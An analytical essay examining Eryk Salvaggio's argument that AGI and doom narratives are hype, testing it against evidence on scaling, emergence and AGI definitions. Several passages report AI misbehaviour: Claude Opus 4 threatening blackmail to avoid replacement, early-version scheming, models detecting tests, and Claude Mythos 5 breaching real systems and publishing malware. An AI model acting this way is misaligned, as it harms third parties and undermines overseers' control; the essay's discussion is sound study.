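# Eryk Salvaggio's critique of AGI and AI doom narratives as hype

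## Who Eryk Salvaggio is and what he argues

Eryk Salvaggio is an artist and researcher who writes about artificial intelligence. He argues that talk of artificial general intelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, credits AI systems with abilities they lack, helps the companies that sell them, and draws attention away from the damage AI does now. He has made this argument mostly in essays for Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, and was still making it in November 2026.

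Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A doom narrative is an account in which advanced AI escapes human control and causes catastrophe. Most of the current dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

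Salvaggio's key word is "myth", by which he means a simplifying story or metaphor that shapes how people understand a technology, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In an interview for Pondering AI's *AI Myths and Mythos with Eryk Salvaggio*, he said that such stories often begin as shorthand among designers for what they are building, and cause trouble when they reach everyone else. His best example is "learning". He has heard people in policy discussions defend a "right to learn" for AI, arguing that nobody would bar a child from a library, so nobody should bar a model from the internet. The metaphor presents a company's decision to collect other people's work as a pupil's education. Salvaggio replies that a child exists before walking into the library, while a model does not exist until a company has gathered the data and built it.

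### From internet art to AI policy

Salvaggio came to the subject through art. He told Pondering AI that he got involved in internet art as a teenager in the 1990s, after a search for news of his favourite band led him to an online exhibition at the Walker Art Center. He later took master's degrees in media and communications at the London School of Economics and in applied cybernetics at the Australian National University, according to his profile on the site of metaLAB, a Harvard group he once belonged to. He was a Tech Policy Press fellow in 2025, and his contributor page there now lists him as a Gates Scholar at the University of Cambridge and an affiliated researcher at a Max Planck Institute in Rome. In the introduction to his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, he says he is not interested in hype or automatic contrarianism.

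Salvaggio's art consists largely of making AI systems fail in interesting ways. Image generators typically start from random pixels and refine them in steps towards what the user has asked for. Salvaggio asks for noise, which by his account the random pixels already are, so the system keeps refining with nothing to aim for and produces swirls of abstract colour. He likes these images because they show the process breaking down instead of recycling the pictures in the training data. He admits some discomfort at paying companies such as OpenAI for the tools he criticises.

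He found a less playful example during a research fellowship at the Flickr Foundation. When he prompted image models for a "stereo view", a nineteenth-century format for three-dimensional photographs, colonial imagery appeared in pictures that had nothing to do with colonies. He traced this to a Library of Congress collection that includes many stereo views from the American occupation of the Philippines. The models reproduced the look of the photographs without the history that the library supplies alongside them.

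Salvaggio cites this background as evidence for his argument. He wrote in 2025 that, in his experience, the machine is fragile and "hopelessly stupid". An artist who looks for failures will find them, which proves that they exist but gives little indication of how often ordinary users encounter them. Much of his hands-on work has also been with image generators, and he himself complains that discussions of AGI conflate different kinds of AI.

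### The main texts

Salvaggio's critique goes back at least to 2 April 2023, when he sent out a newsletter post titled "Fear of AI is Profitable". He first set it out in full in *Challenging The Myths of Generative AI* (August 2024), which sorts misleading stories about AI into myths of control, intelligence and the future. In February 2025, he and fifteen co-authors released a position paper arguing against treating AGI as the goal of AI research.

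Salvaggio published two essays in March 2025. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, he asks why policymakers act as though it were, and opens by complaining that corporate interests have given AI research strange priorities. In *Future Fatigue*, he treats hype (inflated promises or fears that attract money, attention or political favour) as a substitute for lost faith in democratic politics.

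Salvaggio's *The Black Box Myth* (June 2025) begins with a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, cast as an office assistant, wrote messages threatening to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings nobody understands. In his newsletter summary of the piece, Salvaggio accuses the industry of using its ignorance about its own models as a reason to believe the companies, fear the models, or give up on regulating them. He makes his fullest case in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (October 2025), an essay about attending AGI conferences as an unbeliever.

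### The argument

The premises below are a reconstruction of Salvaggio's argument from his essays. He does not divide it into numbered steps himself.

1. Current AI systems are brittle, and people overstate what they can do.
2. "AGI" is so vague that almost anything counts as progress towards it, which suits those who sell it.
3. Doom narratives repeat the overstatement, whatever the speaker's motives.
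4. Promises and doom narratives both draw attention from present harms and from corporate responsibility.

Policy should therefore rest on realistic assessments of the tools that exist.

In 2024 Salvaggio based the first premise on how LLMs work. They produce likely text, which is sometimes true and sometimes not. By October 2025 he had added that companies had achieved many apparent improvements by making the sentences smoother and the interface more reassuring, which users mistook for better reasoning. He does see a serious danger in people building complex systems around machines that they wrongly believe are capable of judgment.

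For the second premise, he draws on the position paper and on what he heard at conferences, where speakers kept saying that a loosely defined superintelligence was six to ten years away.

Salvaggio argues that people who warn that AI may kill everyone and people who sell it, though they seem opposed, share a factual belief about what the technology is or will soon become. His 2024 essay illustrates this with emergence, the appearance in larger models of abilities that smaller ones lack and that nobody predicted. Emergence can lead an investor to think that general intelligence may be close, and a worried listener to think that something dangerous may appear without warning. Salvaggio thinks the evidence for emergence is unsettled, in which case both conclusions are premature. The choice of words also matters, because calling a model's false or threatening text a malfunction makes people trust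 the product less, while calling it deception credits the product with a scheming mind and so makes it sound powerful.

On the fourth premise, Salvaggio points to systems that miscategorize people, a problem he says is not new and remains unsolved. He also objects that people at AGI conferences will discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society but avoid discussing how AI companies might control it. He would rather they discussed the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and whose failings changed how manufacturers build cars. He uses "realistic assessments" to mean roughly treating AI as a product, holding its engineers responsible for its safety, and counting the social effects of deploying it as part of safety.

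Some of these premises could be true while others are false. The third depends on the first, because a warning is only an overstatement if the systems are weaker, or likely to stay weaker, than the warning assumes. The second is more independent, since a vague word can help to sell a good product as well as a bad one. The fourth, about attention, could be false even if the first three were true, because people might worry about extinction and biased software at once. Hardly anyone who fears a catastrophe would reject the conclusion as worded. They would say they are frightened because of a realistic assessment of existing tools and how fast those tools are changing.

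### What he does not say

Salvaggio rejects outright the view that AI risk is a con. In October 2025 he wrote that the AI risk community is "not full of cynics and frauds". He describes its members as well-meaning professionals from many fields and says plenty of them know their scenarios are speculative. His complaint is about their vocabulary and its effects. He is much less charitable to the executives who sell AI. *Future Fatigue* calls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a "master manipulator" of the story that AI will bring shared prosperity, and says that some hucksterism is involved in the hype.

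Salvaggio does not want to abolish AI either. In the same essay, he criticises the part of the anti-AI movement that regards reform as surrender, and says it shares the despair about politics that also feeds the hype. He argues that critics who abandon the technology leave it to whoever wants to use it to gather power. He asks instead for strong regulation and public involvement in design. The uses he approves of include predicting wildfires, managing renewable energy, and keeping ships from hitting whales. These mostly involve data analysis rather than chatbots, so his defence of AI in March 2025 did not extend very far to generative AI, though it went further in 2026.

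### His position in 2026

Salvaggio's conclusion has stayed the same through 2026, but he now concedes more about the models. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) answers a commentary in *Nature* which held that AGI had already arrived, because LLMs show enough breadth and depth to pass the standard people apply to one another. That reasoning is a form of functionalism, the view that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Salvaggio calls its use here circular, because the signs of thought cannot serve as a test for LLMs that engineers have optimised to produce them.

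Salvaggio says he disagrees with critics who conclude that language models are useless. Code either runs or fails to run, so it hardly matters whether a model can program or only acts as if it can. He argues that consoling a lonely person is different, because the words are supposed to come from somebody. In his newsletter post *What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, he proposes "language engines" as a better name than thinking machines. His concession about code is larger than it may look, because if a machine can do a job without thought, showing that it doesn't think does not show that it can't do most jobs, and many definitions of AGI require only that it can do the jobs.

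In November he turned to claims about machine suffering. A paper on what the researchers call the "pain axis" had led to headlines that AI feels pain. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* that the researchers gave models sentences about painful events, each ending in "I feel:", and recorded the models' internal state just before the answer. They did the same with sentences about anger, bad news and painless sensations, and subtracted one set of numbers from the other. When they added the difference back into a running model, it wrote about worthlessness and failure, even if the prompt was about putting something in a drawer. Salvaggio compares this with a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic amplified a feature tied to the Golden Gate Bridge and its model began to answer as though it were the bridge, though nobody concluded that it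 was. The pain researchers say that they have not shown conscious experience, so he mainly criticizes the coverage.

The essay closest to the AGI debate came five days later, in the week that Anthropic began selling shares to the public. It is about recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion".

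In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that models have become markedly better at mathematics and programming. He attributes the gains to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers. He writes that this explanation does not diminish the gains. A year earlier, he had attributed much of the apparent progress to interface design, so his view of the first premise has changed.

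Salvaggio disputes the step from those gains to an explosion. He argues that success at tasks with checkable answers need not carry over to the other abilities that self-improvement would require. A closed loop also needs variety, which he considers difficult but not impossible to supply. Without it, the loop behaves like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. His main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the human authors graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the engineering around an experiment, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and did not drop approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio raises the likely reply that nobody claims today's models can already improve themselves. The experiment still measures how far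 agents had to go in mid-2026, though a single measurement cannot show how quickly they are improving.

On 26 November he appeared on the podcast Tech Won’t Save Us, in the episode *Don’t Fear the “Rogue” AI* (2026). According to the show notes, the story of an all-powerful AI and the regulations that companies propose in response make it harder to push for real remedies to the harms of generative AI, which is almost the same as the fourth premise. In the episode’s listing in *The Nation* (2026), the host, Paris Marx, attributes the story to Big Tech, a blunter claim than Salvaggio made in his own writing about the risk community.

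## Whether AI's abilities are overstated

Salvaggio's first premise mixes a claim about how language models work (by statistical association, without understanding) with claims about what they can do and how reliable they are. He often moves between these claims within a sentence or two. He told Pondering AI that there is "no reasoning occurring in these models", that they make a kind of guess, and that an accurate answer is therefore "kind of a coincidence". A weather forecast is also a guess extrapolated from data, but it is no coincidence when a forecaster is right nine days in ten. Describing how a model works doesn't establish how often it guesses right, which has to be measured.

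### Learning and emergence

Salvaggio's view of how AI models learn is more widely shared than his tone suggests. In his 2024 essay on AI myths, he compared training with natural selection. Nobody informed moths of the patterns on their wings, even if we might say they "learned" them. Training likewise reinforces whatever patterns suit a set of conditions, whereas a student can choose what to learn, or refuse. He called the result a compression algorithm and asked whether it was more likely to start understanding the world or to fool people into thinking that it did.

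In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the process in nearly the same words. He writes that developers are mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. He and Salvaggio agree about what companies are building but disagree about what it can do. Salvaggio's moth comparison is a good argument against a "right to learn" for AI companies, but a poor argument that their models are weak, because natural selection produced working wings without understanding anything.

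Salvaggio takes his definition of emergence from research published in 2022 by Jason Wei and Yi Tay of Google. He cites a list of objections to their view, compiled by the computer scientist Anna Rogers. Some seemingly new abilities may have been in the training data all along, since the datasets were too large for researchers to know what they contained. Others may result from how researchers measure performance.

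The scoring objection is that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all ten right to pass. If it gets each step right half the time, it will pass about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy per step it will pass 35% of the time, and at 99% it will pass 90% of the time.

This takes away the mystery but not the practical problem, because somebody who wants the job done needs all ten steps. In November 2026, when OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause extinction, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Salvaggio treats the doubts about emergence as a reason to discount warnings,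 but not knowing which abilities will come next is also much of what worries the people who give them.

### The blackmail test

Salvaggio's main example is a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened an engineer. Anthropic described the test in the model's system card, a safety report published with its release in May 2025. Testers gave the model emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

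Salvaggio reports that 84% of the responses described blackmail and that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Both statements match the system card, but the 84% figure comes from one version of the scenario, in which the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share those values.

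Salvaggio leaves out that the model strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic deliberately ruled out those options to elicit the extreme behaviour. Its own account was much calmer than the press coverage Salvaggio complains about. Anthropic called such behaviour rare and difficult to elicit in the finished model, found that the model nearly always acted openly, and concluded that its findings did not amount to a major new risk.

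Salvaggio argues that the testers set up a dramatic scenario and the model continued it, as it would if asked for a story. He compares the blackmail case with another in which Anthropic gave the model records from an imaginary drug trial and told it to "act boldly in service of your values". The model wrote emails reporting fraud to the government and a news organisation. He argues that the blackmail no more proves the model has bad intentions than these emails prove it has a conscience.

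The system card contains better evidence for this reading than Salvaggio used. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own experiments, probably because the published transcripts were in its training data. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version schemed so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying it. Anthropic attributed the scheming largely to the model's excessive deference to its instructions.

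Fortune (2025) gave the usual reply, calling the test "highly contrived" but holding that it showed a model capable of "unethical strategic reasoning". Salvaggio would object to the word "reasoning", but the reply doesn't depend on it. An engineer who gets a threatening email from a model has the same problem whether the model was scheming or completing a pattern. Salvaggio himself notes that the model in the drug-trial case used tools that testers had linked to it. If a model has a working email account, it can send a real threat just by continuing a story.

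A staged test cannot show how often ordinary use would supply such a plot. Staged tests may also be getting less informative. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its designers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looks fake. A model might misbehave in a staged test because the plot suggests it should, or behave well because the scene looks like a test.

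Salvaggio says of the model's tendency to answer text with similar text, "We know how that part works." He grants that nobody can yet say how particular correlations arise from the training data, but a safety engineer needs to know that. Claude Opus 4 took the opportunity to blackmail more often than earlier Claude models did, although those models also answered text with similar text. The principle is equally compatible with a model that blackmails, one that reports fraud and one that accepts its replacement politely, so people can use it to explain any of these behaviors afterwards but not to predict them.

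Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network as it produces an output, has begun to explain the part Salvaggio calls opaque. The "pain axis" researchers, for example, changed a model's writing by altering its internal state. But researchers cannot yet predict what a model will do with an engineer's secrets.

### Scaling

Scaling means improving a model by using more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Salvaggio calls the belief that scaling will fix most of AI's problems the scaling myth. He accepts that larger models have improved, though "only to a point", and considers it highly speculative that further scaling will lead to general intelligence. He argues that scraping more text from the same biased sources produces more of the same bias, and that a smaller, carefully chosen dataset can be better for many problems. He also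 notes that companies invoke the belief when they oppose data protections, often mentioning China, and when they ask investors to fund data centres. On Pondering AI he went further and said that progress from scaling was stalling.

His best-known evidence is a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Salvaggio reported in March 2025 that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. He put this under the headline "Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent", but the respondents were judging whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher could think that scaling will fail and still expect AGI in five years by some other route.

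Salvaggio also quotes the finding that 77% would prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. People who thought AGI was close and dangerous would have particularly good reasons to share this preference. The vagueness of "AGI" makes both results harder to interpret.

The best evidence on the supposed stall came out in November 2026. It concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to solve problems and act as an assistant. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of such probabilities over a whole test set:

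loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each word, given the words before it)

Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, which may be part of a word, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), working for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

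Salvaggio has a point about the years before the break. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's progress came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Salvaggio noticed that move at the time, telling the podcast Pondering AI that OpenAI had begun using more language generation to check its language generation. He took this as a sign that the industry was backing away from scale.

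If the turn to reasoning models was a retreat, it was still productive. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several possible trends on four measures of capability by testing how well each trend predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The paper came out just as pretraining was picking up again.

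It is less clear how long the new pace will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and is a poor basis for long-range forecasts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Even on gw's account, though, scaling up pretraining must still improve models.

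The evidence supports Salvaggio better on what drove the gains. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) is that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, so developers could get the same result each year with about a sixth of the computation.

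In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out where such savings come from. They trained small models on combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design 3.7 times. This is close to what Salvaggio said about carefully chosen data, but the improvement in data included broader scrapes as well as better filtering, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

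Salvaggio was therefore right to doubt scale alone, but he was wrong to expect progress to stall. Kaplan's statement also weakens the conclusion Salvaggio drew from the AAAI survey. If most progress comes from better methods, the 76% of respondents could be entirely right about scaling current methods without AGI being any further away.

### Interface design and ability

Salvaggio contrasts "user experience design tricks" with changes to a system's core architecture, and gives good examples of the tricks. ChatGPT's chat window made a program that extends a piece of text seem to hold a conversation. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok appeared after promises of a "maximum truth-seeking AI", but Salvaggio found that its distinctive character came from a line of hidden instructions telling it to provide "truthful and based insights".

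But AI systems can change in more than their core architecture and presentation. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and a "harness", the software around the model, lets it apply what it knows. A harness is a design feature in a sense, but one that lets a model run its code, see the error and try again does more than reassure the user, because the model can correct its mistakes.

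Presentation cannot explain some of the evidence of AI's abilities. Researchers compute pretraining loss from the raw model, before training it to chat, so a more reassuring interface could not have produced the steep fall in loss in 2026.

In June 2025, Salvaggio wrote that whatever appears most often in a model's training data also appears most often in its text, and concluded that promises about future abilities deserved less trust. But if a model solves a problem nobody has solved before, the answer cannot have been the most common thing in its training data.

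Salvaggio's 2026 position that training on checkable answers has produced real gains fits Epoch AI's finding about reasoning models much better. It also suggests that the gains will be firmest in tasks such as writing proofs, which a computer can check in a way that it can't check a business strategy or a diplomatic letter.

Research skill is an intermediate case. Salvaggio relies on the experiment in which AI agents chose poor hypotheses for machine-learning papers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports, based on METR's evaluations of public models, that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Agents may therefore get better at choosing hypotheses, and it may be hard to tell when they have.

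### Reliability

Salvaggio's claim that the systems are brittle has held up best. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

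Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Investigators re-ran the incident from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the outputs without the work that led to them. Anthropic named two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when that could do harm.

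This looks a lot like Salvaggio's account of the blackmail test. Someone gave the model a story and it kept following that story, this time with real victims. His word "brittle" fits that behaviour, but his phrase "hopelessly stupid" does not. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 got around several obstacles that would have stopped a weaker system. Salvaggio worries most about people trusting machines with jobs the machines can't do. Here the machines were good enough at the job to do damage but had too little judgment to stop when they should have.

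The incidents give limited support to the doom narrative. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic ships with its products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly roughly 30% of the time. Salvaggio could reasonably call this an engineering failure and ask who was responsible.

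The investigation is also the best available test of the claim "We know how that part works". Anthropic had the transcripts, the training data and access to the model's internal workings, and it could not identify a single root cause. In July it said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements, which is close to what Salvaggio has been saying about these systems since 2024. Its analyses of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 sometimes sounded more certain than its internal state warranted. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, nor would knowing that language models continue text.

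## What "AGI" means and whom the term serves

Salvaggio's second premise is that "AGI" is so vague that companies can present almost any new product as a step towards it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including Salvaggio, made the fullest case for this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

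### The six traps

The authors wrote for AI researchers, who they think have a special duty to help others tell hype from reality. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

1. Illusion of consensus: people share a word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. The authors quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who wrote that researchers hope to build AGI but "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like".
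2. Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute. One team took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination".
3. Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices. Proposals to define "universal intelligence" do this when they never examine which abilities are worth having.
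4. Goal lottery: luck or incentives decide what a field pursues, whatever its merits. Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation, though the scores are a poor guide to performance in real use.
5. Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. The authors list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and complain that most papers never say which one they mean.
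6. Normalized exclusion: the people who set the goals leave out other communities and disciplines. Journalists, for example, repeat claims that AI will replace the experts in some field without asking those experts.

The paper ends by recommending specificity, pluralism, and inclusion. Specificity means that researchers should state their goals precisely enough for others to judge them. Pluralism means pursuing many goals by many methods, which would involve distributing computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. Inclusion means letting more people help set the goals, among them users, experts from other fields, and the workers who label training data.

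Showing that AGI makes these traps worse is harder than showing that they exist. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, one of the paper's authors, told Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix on the podcast episode *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI, and that he was surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found thoughtful (Hendrix, 2025). The paper supports its claim with examples and does not compare research aimed at AGI with other AI research. The examples are enough for the illusion of consensus, since a vague word clearly helps people to think they agree. Benchmark-chasing is a weaker case, because researchers were competing over scores on narrow tasks such as image recognition long before AGI became a corporate slogan.

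### Where Salvaggio goes further

Salvaggio retold the traps for policymakers in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, and warned that his co-authors might not share his version. To illustrate the illusion of consensus, he traced how the definition of AGI shifted in a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They began with a system that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" and weakened this several times, ending with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this would include calculators. But most of the versions he quotes share the same core, a machine that does the desk work of a skilled person, so Klein and Buchanan may have known roughly what they meant even though they struggled to phrase it.

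His criticism of alignment goes well beyond the paper. He argues that talk of aligning machines with "human values" takes far too broad a view of the human, because people disagree about values and must remain free to do so. Most people have no part in the discussion, so engineers end up treating political disputes as technical problems. He notes that people in these conversations sometimes ask how AI could help a society decide how to share its resources, but more often ask how to build an AI intelligent enough to distribute them itself. On Hendrix's podcast he said that "if you solve democracy, you ultimately end democracy", and compared democracy to a term paper. A student writes one in order to think, so a machine that supplies the finished paper defeats the purpose.

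This is a good objection to the half of alignment that involves choosing which values a system should serve, because engineers have no special authority to make that choice. The other half is getting the system to do what it is asked to do, whoever is asking. When Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software during a security exercise, people didn't need a vote to know this was unwelcome. A society that had settled all its arguments democratically would still need engineers to make its machines follow the result.

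### AGI as a political proposal

At the end of the podcast, Salvaggio said, "AGI is a political organization. It is a way of organizing society." He meant that no such technology exists yet, so the word refers to a social order that somebody wants, and the definitions of AGI show which one. He advised policymakers to treat AGI as a political proposal and ask whether they would accept it if it came with a different technology.

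OpenAI's definitions are a good example. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To judge whether a system qualifies, someone must first decide which work counts as valuable. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company instead describes systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is a different threshold because a system could be smarter than humans and still be unable to do physical work such as plumbing.

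Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to recognise AGI only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is precise, but it includes no technical criterion. Under later terms, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his history of the clause (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until an expert panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want it late, so both needed a precise definition. Companies that are vague about AGI in public can evidently define it exactly when the word might cost them money, which lends support to Salvaggio's complaint.

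The companies dropped the clause in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The day before OpenAI announced the new terms, its chief executive published a new statement of the company's aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The German news site heise online summarized its report, *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), as "Less AGI, more power question". Euronews (2026) compared the statement with the 2018 charter and found that OpenAI now expects society to contend with each new level of AI capability and work out the way forward together. So OpenAI had begun to present its aims as partly political, much as Salvaggio had urged politicians to read them. Although the statement puts less emphasis on AGI, Altman still envisions flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", so dropping the term may do less to reduce hype than its critics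 hope.

Salvaggio's other two examples are wrong. He writes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defined AGI as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". The phrase comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where it is part of his definition of "powerful AI". Amodei writes that he dislikes the term AGI, and in a footnote he calls it imprecise and burdened with hype, which is also Salvaggio's complaint. He repeated his definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, saying that a discussion of risk should start by specifying the level of AI in question.

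Salvaggio also writes that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, counts any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million as AGI. (On the podcast, Salvaggio put the starting sum at $10,000.) But Suleyman proposed this task in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023) as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed between existing AI and AGI. He still called it a milestone on the way to AGI in January 2026, as Agarwal (2026) reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. The appendix of the position paper Salvaggio co-wrote gives Suleyman's actual definition of AGI, an AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

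The second mistake matters more, because Salvaggio used the money-making test on the podcast as his example of a definition that reveals a political vision. Suleyman did describe a changed society, with AI systems that lobby, hire, help to win elections and take enemy territory. But he offered the test as a warning, and thought people should discuss such a system, and probably pause, before anyone released it. Amodei likewise expects that AI will eventually become so cheap and effective that the current economic system no longer makes sense, and that society will have to discuss what should replace it. Both men base their political conclusions on predictions about what AI will be able to do.

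Other definitions in the paper's appendix divide the same way. In 1997, Mark Gubrud described systems that could replace human brains in industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. François Chollet defines AGI as a system that efficiently learns new skills and solves problems nobody designed or trained it for, a definition that implies no particular social order. Salvaggio's claim works for definitions based on jobs and profits, but much less well for those based on ability.

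A political proposal can also be technically feasible. A plan for a dam, for example, affects who gets water and whose village floods, but the dam may still work. Lazar and Pascal ask Salvaggio's political question from the opposite starting point. They note that the people building the most advanced systems expect AGI within two to five years, and ask whether democracies should allow people to pursue it, a question that is more urgent if Salvaggio is wrong about the technology.

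### Hype as a substitute for politics

In *Future Fatigue*, Salvaggio tries to explain why such a vague idea appeals to so many people. He calls hype a tool for "recruiting investors and limiting regulatory interference", but thinks it works because many Americans find democracy exhausting. He draws on a talk by the political scientist Jascha Bareis, who suggested that AI hype grew out of a "democratic fatigue" in which citizens see the social safety net as an obstacle to their own wealth. The hype appeals to people who have given up on building coalitions because it offers rational solutions to irrational debates, and to people who no longer trust institutions or experts because it offers machines that will do the same work.

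Salvaggio thinks the timing helped. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that brought LLMs to wide attention, appeared in 2020, when the pandemic forced people to reach schools and doctors through screens. He says they learned which buttons to push and lost the habit of judging sources.

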